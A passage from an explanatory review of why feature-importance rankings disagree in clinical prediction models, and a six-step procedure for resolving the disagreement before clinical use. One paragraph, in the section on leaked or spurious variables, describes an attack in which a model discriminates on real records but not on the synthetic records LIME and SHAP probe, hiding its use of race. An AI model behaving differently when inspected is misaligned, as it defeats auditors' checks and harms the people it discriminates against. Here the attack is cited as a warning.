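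The most direct evidence on clinicians comes from Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them two cases in which a tool had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate. Two explanation methods each listed three main factors. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that had set off the alarm first, and the second method left it out. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

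The clinicians were not very concerned about these conflicts as long as the prediction was accurate, but this finding rests on a few remarks. Three of the 14 said that different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision, and three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. Rahman and colleagues also included no false alarms, so we cannot tell from the interviews whether conflicting explanations would help a clinician reject a wrong prediction.

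Experiments with a single explanation give some reason to doubt that explanations help people judge when to trust a model. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave advice without necessarily helping them recognise bad advice. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see how the model weighted its inputs. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a model's predictions improved clinicians' estimates of gestational age, but adding explanations did not significantly change their trust or reliance.

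*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that, in a review of ten studies, explanations increased clinicians' trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and could do either in two. More trust is an improvement only if the predictions are reliable, so these counts are little evidence of whether explanations make care safer.

### Dropping a costly test

If a ward wants to stop paying for urea tests, the relevant score is refit importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts when it is refitted without urea. In the worked case this is zero, so it is harmless that a filter ranks urea second of three. It is also harmless if LASSO drops urea while a permutation ranking puts it near the top, provided that a model refitted without urea predicts just as well in new patients.

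The ward should wait before dropping urea if estimates disagree about how much performance a model loses when refitted without it. If leaving out urea lowers the AUC by 0.001 at one hospital and 0.03 at another, the ward does not yet know how large its own loss would be. The same applies if the loss is negligible for a logistic regression but not for the gradient boosting model the ward uses.

Agreement can also mislead. Every correct refit ranking in the worked case puts creatinine and urea below age, with scores of 0.19 and 0. Yet if the ward dropped both blood tests, the squared error would rise by 1.00, rather than the roughly 0.19 those scores suggest, because each test was scored with the other still available.

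If the ward stopped measuring creatinine, it would also have to replace the model. If it kept the old equation and filled in the average creatinine value, the error would again rise by 1.00 instead of 0.19. A test that adds nothing to the model may still be necessary for other reasons, such as choosing a safe dose of a drug.

### Looking for leaked or spurious variables

A leaked variable contains information that will not be available when the model makes its prediction. Suppose the records for a kidney injury model include whether each patient saw a kidney specialist, and that 90% of patients with kidney injury did, compared with 5% of the others. This variable alone has an AUC of 0.925. A filter would rank it near the top, LASSO would keep it, and either shuffling it or refitting the model without it would probably make the predictions much worse.

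If most of those consultations took place after the diagnosis, all the methods would be rating a variable as important because it leaks the diagnosis. Testing on held-out patients from the same records would not reveal this, since their entries have the same fault. When the model is used on a real ward, no specialist would have seen the patient yet, so the entry would be "no" for everyone and its AUC would be 0.5.

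For this check, a high rank from any one method is enough reason to investigate a variable, even if another method ranks it low. If the records also contained the specialist's bill, the consultation and the bill could each have a refit importance near zero because either can replace the other, but a filter would still rank both high. Given that disagreement, deployment should wait until someone has found out when staff make each entry. Disagreement over whether creatinine or urine output ranks first need not delay deployment, as long as both measurements are available in time.

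The problem is less obvious in the deterioration study, where all three top-five lists include at least one count of how often staff took measurements. Brankovic and colleagues interpret these counts as signs that a patient was already receiving more care. Nurses tend to check a patient more often when they are worried, so the models' predictions may partly reflect the nurses' judgement. More frequent readings also make it more likely that one will set off the alert, which is the outcome being predicted. The counts are not leaks if they are available at the time of prediction, but a hospital's switch to automatic monitoring could change them even if its patients stayed the same.

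Clinical knowledge helps most when a predictor is implausible. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, written by infectious disease specialists, points out that strange associations, or the absence of expected ones, can reveal bias or data errors. An obvious predictor to check this way is corneal ulcer, which all three methods ranked high in the study by Markus and colleagues. But a specialist consultation looks reasonable in a kidney model, so a clinician could easily miss that leak.

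Methods can also agree that a variable does not matter and be wrong. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on LIME and SHAP, both of which test a model on artificial records. An attacker can build a model that discriminates on real people's records but not on the artificial ones. Both methods could then indicate, for example, that the model ignores race when it actually uses it.

### Choosing a treatment target

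Agreement between importance methods does not show that treating a predictor would help. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are severely ill, and doctors give a certain drug to 80% of them and to 10% of the others. Whether or not they receive the drug, 50% of the severely ill patients and 5% of the others develop kidney injury. Overall, 35% of treated patients and 7% of untreated patients then develop kidney injury, even though the drug has no effect on it.

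If the records do not include severity, the drug is a useful predictor by every standard. It is associated with kidney injury, an accurate model relies on it, and removing it makes the predictions worse. If researchers add severity to the records, the methods disagree, which is more informative than their earlier agreement. The drug is still associated with kidney injury, but its refit importance falls to zero.

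A real cause can also rank low. Suppose low blood pressure damages the kidneys, and a fall in urine output is the first sign of the damage. A filter would rank blood pressure high, but blood pressure might have little refit importance in a model that already includes urine output. This disagreement would not cast doubt on blood pressure as a treatment target. Length of stay, by contrast, ranked first by two methods in the deterioration study, but Brankovic and colleagues point out in their checklist that clinicians cannot act on it.

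Disagreement between estimates of a treatment's effect, rather than between importance rankings, should stop a treatment decision. If a drug appears harmful before researchers adjust for illness severity but harmless afterwards, doctors have no good reason to withdraw it, even if every importance ranking puts it first.

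## What to do about inconsistent rankings before clinical use

Averaging two conflicting rankings doesn't help if they measure different things. The six steps below start with deciding what the ranking is for and end with a review by clinicians. The order matters because a later step can't repair an earlier mistake. For example, repeating the analysis won't make a filter score measure what a blood test adds to the other tests.

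### Step 1: Choose the score that fits the decision

Before anyone sees a ranking, the team should write down the decision it will support, the importance score that suits that decision, and how large a difference would change the decision. Otherwise, someone with three rankings can easily choose the one they hoped for.

| Decision | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Which tests can the hospital stop ordering? | Refit importance, removing together all the tests it would drop |
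| Does the model rely on something it shouldn't? | Permutation importance, plus a filter to catch duplicated leaks |
| Which variables are associated with the disease? | A filter score for each variable on its own |
| What should doctors treat? | None of these scores, because the question is causal |

Many disagreements end at this step because the two methods turn out to measure different quantities. The checks proposed by Sarpong and Commey are also meant to detect this. The step has failed if nobody can name a result that would change the decision. For example, a ward that would keep measuring creatinine whatever its rank doesn't need a ranking to make that choice.

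### Step 2: Keep selection inside the resampling

Suppose a researcher has 100 patients and 1,000 predictors that are pure noise. The best predictor will have a correlation of about 0.33 with the outcome by luck. If the researcher selects it using all 100 patients before running cross-validation, it will seem to predict the outcome in the test patients too, because the researcher used their data to select it. Its permutation importance will be too high for the same reason.

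To avoid this, the researcher has to repeat the selection in every round:

1. Divide the patients into five parts and set one part aside.
2. Using only the other four parts, fill in missing values, select predictors and fit the model.
3. Measure performance and permutation importance on the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has been set aside once.

Feature selection will choose different predictors in different rounds. When it drops a predictor, that predictor's importance for the round is zero, since the model doesn't use it. If creatinine scores 0.020 in three rounds and is dropped in the other two, its average is 0.012. The paper should report both this average and that creatinine was selected in three of the five rounds.

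*ROOFS*, by Bakhmach, Dufossé and colleagues (2026), presents a software package that does this for many selection methods at once. They tested it on 435 patients with advanced lung cancer, using 374 variables to predict whether the cancer would progress within six months of starting immunotherapy. They drew 100 bootstrap resamples, in which some patients appear more than once and others not at all. On each resample, they repeated the whole process, from filling in missing values to fitting the model, for 23 selection methods and 11 types of model.

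The best of these 253 combinations had an AUC of 0.72. Bakhmach and colleagues corrected each combination's AUC for overfitting but didn't correct for choosing the best one afterwards, so 0.72 is probably slightly too high.

A clear drop in performance among patients whose data weren't used to select predictors suggests that the selection step has failed. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable machine learning model with SHAP explanations predicts spontaneous bleeding*, studied children with acute liver failure. They don't say whether they selected predictors using only the training patients. Their model's AUC was 0.858 in the internal test patients and 0.839 in 153 children at a second site, so any leak between training and test patients probably did little harm.

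### Step 3: Repeat the ranking and report ties

A single ranking does not show how easily the order could have been different. When Bakhmach and colleagues applied LASSO to all their lung cancer patients, it selected 25 of the 374 variables. Across 100 resamples, it selected only 12 of those 25 at least half the time, and none every time. The resampled lists ranged from 13 to 42 variables, and 255 variables appeared in at least one.

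The team should therefore repeat the ranking over resamples, random seeds and models that perform almost equally well. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over retrained models, but this accounts only for variation between seeds. Xiong and colleagues fitted ten types of model to the same eight predictors, with AUCs between 0.840 and 0.858. They based their main ranking on gradient boosting, which had the highest AUC, but logistic regression's was only 0.004 lower, so there was little reason to prefer one model's ranking over the other's.

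Aich, Hewage and Murshed (2025), in *Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores*, set a rule in advance for which predictors to call stable. They predicted death from breast cancer within five years among 1,363 patients, 325 of whom died of it. They used five-fold cross-validation and shuffled each predictor five times in each held-out part, which gave 25 estimates of its permutation importance. A predictor counted as stable if the 2.5th percentile of its estimates was above zero and at least 80% of them were positive. These were the top four clinical predictors:

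| Predictor | Average loss of AUC | 2.5th to 97.5th percentile | Positive estimates | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham Prognostic Index | 0.020 | −0.002 to 0.037 | 92% | no |
| Tumour size | 0.016 | −0.003 to 0.034 | 88% | no |
| Age at diagnosis | 0.013 | 0.002 to 0.025 | 96% | yes |
| Number of positive lymph nodes | 0.012 | −0.002 to 0.021 | 92% | no |

Age was the only clinical predictor that passed. The 80% condition made no difference, because the 2.5th percentile of 25 numbers lies between the smallest and second smallest, so it can be above zero only if at least 24 of the 25 (96%) are positive.

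Reporting the spread of the estimates is better than reporting only a ranking. Tumour size probably appears unimportant in the last column because the Nottingham index is calculated from tumour size, lymph nodes and grade, all of which are also in the model, so these predictors can substitute for one another. Each held-out part also contained only about 65 deaths, which makes every estimate noisy. A reader who saw only the last column could still conclude that age matters in breast cancer and tumour size doesn't.

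The same caution applies to the genes. None of the 489 genes passed, but a model that used only gene activity had an AUC of 0.721. The genes were informative as a group, even though Aich and colleagues could not say which ones mattered.

The table is better evidence for a four-way tie than for an order. To compare two predictors, the team can count how often each outranks the other across the resamples, and report a tie unless one ranks higher in, say, 95% of them. The 25 estimates in the breast cancer study are too few for this because they come from only five fitted models. If doubling the number of resamples changes which predictors are tied, the original number was too small.

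The resampling method also affects how many variables are selected. The best filter in the lung cancer study selected 22 variables from the full data but up to 72 from the bootstrap resamples. This increase disappeared when Bakhmach and colleagues instead drew 80% of the patients without repeats, perhaps because repeated patients make chance patterns look stronger.

### Step 4: Group correlated predictors and score the group

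Two predictors, such as creatinine and urea, can tie because they carry the same information, and more resamples will not break that kind of tie. The team can instead score the two together. For permutation importance, they replace each patient's creatinine and urea with both values from one other patient, which keeps the pair intact. For refit importance, they remove both tests and refit the model.

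In the creatinine, urea and age case, the separate scores put the predictors in several different orders. The grouped scores all give the same order:

| Score | Creatinine and urea together | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the outcome (best combination of the pair) | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Permutation importance, true equation | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| Permutation importance, weight split equally between the blood tests | 1.90 | 1.28 |
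| Refit importance | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The pair also ranks above age in all the linear models that perform almost equally well, those with an error of up to 1.05. Across these models, creatinine's own permutation importance ranges from well below age's to far above it, but the pair's importance always exceeds age's by at least 0.15.

Averaging variables' separate scores is not a substitute for scoring them as a group. The average for creatinine and urea is 1.00 under the true equation and 0.50 under the equal split, both below age's score of 1.28.

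Luo, Li and Cao (2026), in *GRASP*, use groups for selection. They fit a gradient boosting model, average the SHAP scores within each group of predictors, and then fit a logistic regression that minimises:

prediction error + λ × Σ (weight of group × √(sum of the group's squared coefficients))

The square root affects whole groups in a similar way to how LASSO's absolute values affect single variables, so the members of a group enter or leave the model together. Groups with higher SHAP scores get smaller weights and are therefore penalized less. The effect is modest at typical scores, since a group with an average SHAP score of 0.1 is penalized only about 10% less than a group with a score of zero. Because GRASP averages within groups, it can undervalue a group like creatinine and urea.

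Luo and colleagues tested GRASP on deaths in a US health survey, and then on 15,082 people in the UK Biobank:

| | GRASP | LASSO | SHAP ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors kept | 23 | 44 | 43 |
| Stability (adjusted for list length) | 0.593 | 0.382 | 0.398 |
| Accuracy of logistic regression, US survey | 0.783 | 0.786 | 0.785 |
| Accuracy of logistic regression, UK Biobank | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.735 |

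The gain in stability is large, and a list half as long is easier to use on a ward. However, the SHAP ranking kept 43 predictors only because Luo and colleagues chose to keep the top half of 86. Accuracy is also a weak test here. In the UK Biobank, a random forest that predicted survival for everyone was 94.6% accurate, exactly the same as the forest built on GRASP's predictors. Luo and colleagues don't explain how they formed the groups, so it is hard to tell how much of the stability comes from grouping.

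Ranking predictors in groups can also mislead. A group of ten weak tests can outrank one strong test just because it is larger, and a useless predictor looks important when it shares a group with a useful one, as Maasland and colleagues found. The team should form the groups from clinical knowledge and the correlations among predictors, without looking at the outcome. If moving one borderline predictor to another group changes the order, the grouping is too arbitrary to resolve the disagreement between the rankings.

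### Step 5: Refit the model without the disputed predictor

A grouped score shows that kidney tests matter, but not whether the ward needs both tests. To find out, the team can refit the model without urea and compare the two versions on the same new patients. The comparison should cover calibration and the effect on decisions as well as the AUC.

Net benefit measures the effect on decisions. It depends on the threshold, which is the predicted risk at which doctors would act:

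net benefit = true positives ÷ patients − (false positives ÷ patients) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

Doctors who act at a risk of 20% accept four false positives for each true positive, so net benefit is the number of true positives minus a quarter of the false positives, divided by the number of patients. Suppose that among 1,000 patients the model with urea gives 90 true and 200 false positives, and the model without it gives 88 and 204. The net benefit is 0.040 with urea and 0.037 without it. Dropping urea would therefore be as bad as missing three more patients per 1,000 with no change in false positives, and ward staff can weigh that against the cost of 1,000 urea tests.

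Both versions need the same recalibration before the comparison. In the breast cancer study, the clinical model's predicted risks were wrong by 13 percentage points on average, because Aich and colleagues had weighted the patients to balance deaths and survivors. Recalibration reduced the error to about 3 points. A difference in calibration between two models could easily hide the effect of one blood test.

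The team should also count the patients whose predicted risk crosses the threshold when urea is dropped, because two models with the same AUC can flag different people. For 32% of patients in the lung cancer study, more than a tenth of the resampled LASSO models gave a different classification from the LASSO model fitted to everyone. The figure was 23% with the best filter.

A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that a predictor is safe to drop. Aich and colleagues compared their clinical score with a combined clinical and genetic score in 317 outside patients, 85 of whom died. The combined score's Brier score was lower by 0.012, with a 95% interval from 0.024 lower to 0.001 higher, so the data are compatible with either a useful improvement or none. If the interval for the loss from dropping a predictor includes both zero and a loss the ward would not accept, this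 step has failed, and the ward should keep the test until it has data on more patients.

### Step 6: Review the result with clinicians

Clinicians know things that the data do not contain, such as when staff fill in a field or whether a test result usually arrives too late to use. But they risk keeping just the variables they recognise, and the ranking can then only confirm what they already believed.

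Familiarity can influence which variables are chosen even before any analysis. Xiong and colleagues chose their 34 candidate variables using clinical expertise and earlier research, then described the final predictors as consistent with earlier research. That consistency is partly a result of how they chose the candidates. Familiarity can also influence the final selection. In the 2025 multi-step study of intensive care records, researchers used the medical literature to shorten their list at the end.

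Luo and colleagues count agreement with published findings as a merit of their method. Lactate dehydrogenase is an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells, and in the GRASP model its effect on predicted risk changed at about 169 units per litre. They call this the best match to a published cut-off of 315, since LASSO and the SHAP ranking gave about 144. But the least stable method they tested came equally close, and 169 is only about half of 315. The published figure also comes from intensive care patients with heart failure, not the general population.

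Plausible explanations are also easy to find. Aich and colleagues cite research linking several of their top-ranked genes to breast cancer, although none of the genes passed their stability rule. They state that the citations establish only biological plausibility.

The team can show reviewers the predictors in random order, without ranks, and ask them to give a reason for each removal. Good reasons are that the value arrives too late, that it reflects a local habit, or that staff record it unreliably. Unfamiliarity is a reason to investigate a predictor but not to remove it. After any removal, the team should repeat step 5.

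The team can also add to the list a few variables that the model doesn't use. If the reviewers explain those as readily as the real predictors, the review doesn't work as a check.

### Keeping only the predictors that every method chooses

Many studies skip most of these steps and keep only the predictors that every selection method chose. Xiong and colleagues did this with Boruta, which chose 18 of their 34 variables, and LASSO, which chose nine. Their model used the eight variables that both methods chose: infection, hepatorenal syndrome (kidney failure caused by liver disease), multiple organ failure, platelets, fibrinogen, D-dimer, total protein and lactate. Chance alone would give an overlap of 4.8 variables, so the chance-corrected index is 0.76, which is high.

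The overlap is nearly the same as LASSO's list, so, like LASSO, it tends to keep only one of several correlated predictors. For example, albumin makes up more than half of the total protein in blood. Boruta chose both, but LASSO chose only total protein, so a reader of the final list could wrongly conclude that albumin doesn't help predict bleeding. Xiong and colleagues fitted all ten models to the eight shared predictors, so the models' similar AUCs don't show what the other 11 predictors would have added.

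Keeping only the predictors that both methods select can give a much worse model than using either list. In the creatinine, urea and age case, suppose one method selects creatinine and age, and the other selects urea and age. The first model has an error of 1.00 and the second 1.19. Only age is on both lists, and a model using age alone has an error of 2.00. Keeping every predictor on either list would give an error of 1.00 but require one redundant blood test.

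Keeping only the predictors that every method finds becomes stricter as methods are added. If each method has an 80% chance of finding a weak but real predictor, and the methods err independently, three methods will all find it 51% of the time and five will all find it 33% of the time. The rule removes noise predictors even faster, so it is attractive when false positives would cause serious problems.

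Bakhmach and colleagues measured this trade-off for methods that look for consensus across resamples instead of across methods. Bolasso, stability selection and Stabl all run LASSO many times and keep the predictors it selects most often. To know the right answer, Bakhmach and colleagues kept the patients' real measurements but simulated an outcome from 19 of them. The AUC and stability below are for the real outcome, after they had removed the most redundant variables and kept 214:

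| Method | AUC | Stability | True predictors found | Noise predictors selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with adjusted p-values | 0.72 | 0.39 | 92% | 10% |
| LASSO | 0.69 | 0.34 | 59% | 2% |
| Bolasso | 0.69 | 0.34 | 49% | 1% |
| Stability selection | 0.67 | 0.30 | 46% | 1% |
| Stabl | 0.64 | 0.25 | 31% | 0% |
| CIFE (a filter based on mutual information) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 16% | 8% |

The consensus methods selected almost no noise, but they missed more than half of the true predictors and were no more stable than plain LASSO. CIFE was by far the most stable of these methods but found the fewest true predictors, so stable selection is not evidence that a method has found the right variables.

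The p-value filter looks best here, but about half of the variables it selected were noise, because it kept 10% of the noise predictors, or about 20 variables. The simulation also favours the filter, because Bakhmach and colleagues chose the 19 true predictors by their adjusted p-values in a survival regression, which is similar to how the filter works. A gradient boosting model with no selection had an AUC of 0.71, so the case for the filter rests more on its shorter list than on better predictions.

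Dessì and Pes (2015), in *Similarity of feature selection methods*, argue that a variable deserves more confidence when dissimilar methods choose it, and that agreement between similar methods does little to confirm that it is relevant. They compared eight methods on 16 data sets of web advertisements, news articles and gene activity. In the advertising data, three filters that score each variable separately chose exactly the same top 20, so selection by all three is in effect evidence from only one method.

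Methods that consider variables together agreed little with one another on short lists of variables in the news data, where their overlap, corrected for chance, averaged less than 0.10. Changing how many variables recursive elimination removed at each round also noticeably changed its list.

Dessì and Pes's argument also applies to Boruta and LASSO, although they did not test either. Boruta uses permutation importance from a random forest, so its agreement with a forest's permutation ranking adds little evidence. Boruta and LASSO work very differently, so the eight predictors that both selected in the liver study have somewhat better support. But both methods were applied to data from the same children, so an unusual sample or a leaked variable could distort both results. Agreement in patients from another hospital would be stronger evidence than agreement with a third method on the same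 data.

A team that has already run several methods can pool the predictors from all the resulting lists as candidates, group the correlated ones, and refit the model to decide what to drop.

### What the reporting and appraisal guidelines require

Two guidelines cover most of steps 2 and 5. TRIPOD+AI, by Collins and colleagues, lists what researchers should report, including predictor selection, every other step of building the model, and enough detail for others to run it. It does not prescribe a selection method.

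*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging a prediction study, 16 on model development and 18 on evaluation. One is whether the predictors are available when the model is meant to be used, which should catch leaks such as a consultation recorded after the diagnosis. Others cover whether the researchers kept test data separate, repeated all development steps in each resample, and assessed calibration, discrimination and net benefit.

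None of the 34 questions concerns importance rankings or explanations, and TRIPOD+AI does not cover them either. Researchers could therefore satisfy both guidelines and still publish a top-ten list without reporting how they calculated it or how often the order changed. Moons and colleagues designed their tool to assess the quality and performance of models, so rankings are outside its scope.

Many studies do not report even what the guidelines cover. The systematic review *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST because many of the studies it included left out details such as safeguards against leakage. The newer version would mostly have measured poor reporting. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2026) offers a scoring system that should make such gaps easier to compare across fields.

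Until the guidelines cover rankings, authors can add the details readers need: the importance score, the performance measure behind it, whether it comes from training or held-out patients, the number of shuffles and resamples, the groups of variables, and the software version.

### How to describe a disputed ranking to clinicians

Most clinicians will not read those details, so the model also needs a short plain statement. It should say what is settled, what is tied and why, and which decisions the ranking does not support. For the creatinine, urea and age case, it could read:

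> This model estimates kidney damage from creatinine, urea and age. The two blood tests together matter more than age, since removing both doubles the model's error from 1.00 to 2.00, while removing age raises it to 1.64. We do not rank creatinine and urea separately, because they carry much of the same information and equally accurate models can rely on either. You can leave urea out of this model without losing accuracy, but leaving out creatinine raises the error to 1.19. Either omission requires the version of the model that we fitted without the missing test. These results describe prediction, so they do not show that lowering creatinine or urea would protect the kidneys, and they are not a reason to cancel a test that you need for another purpose.
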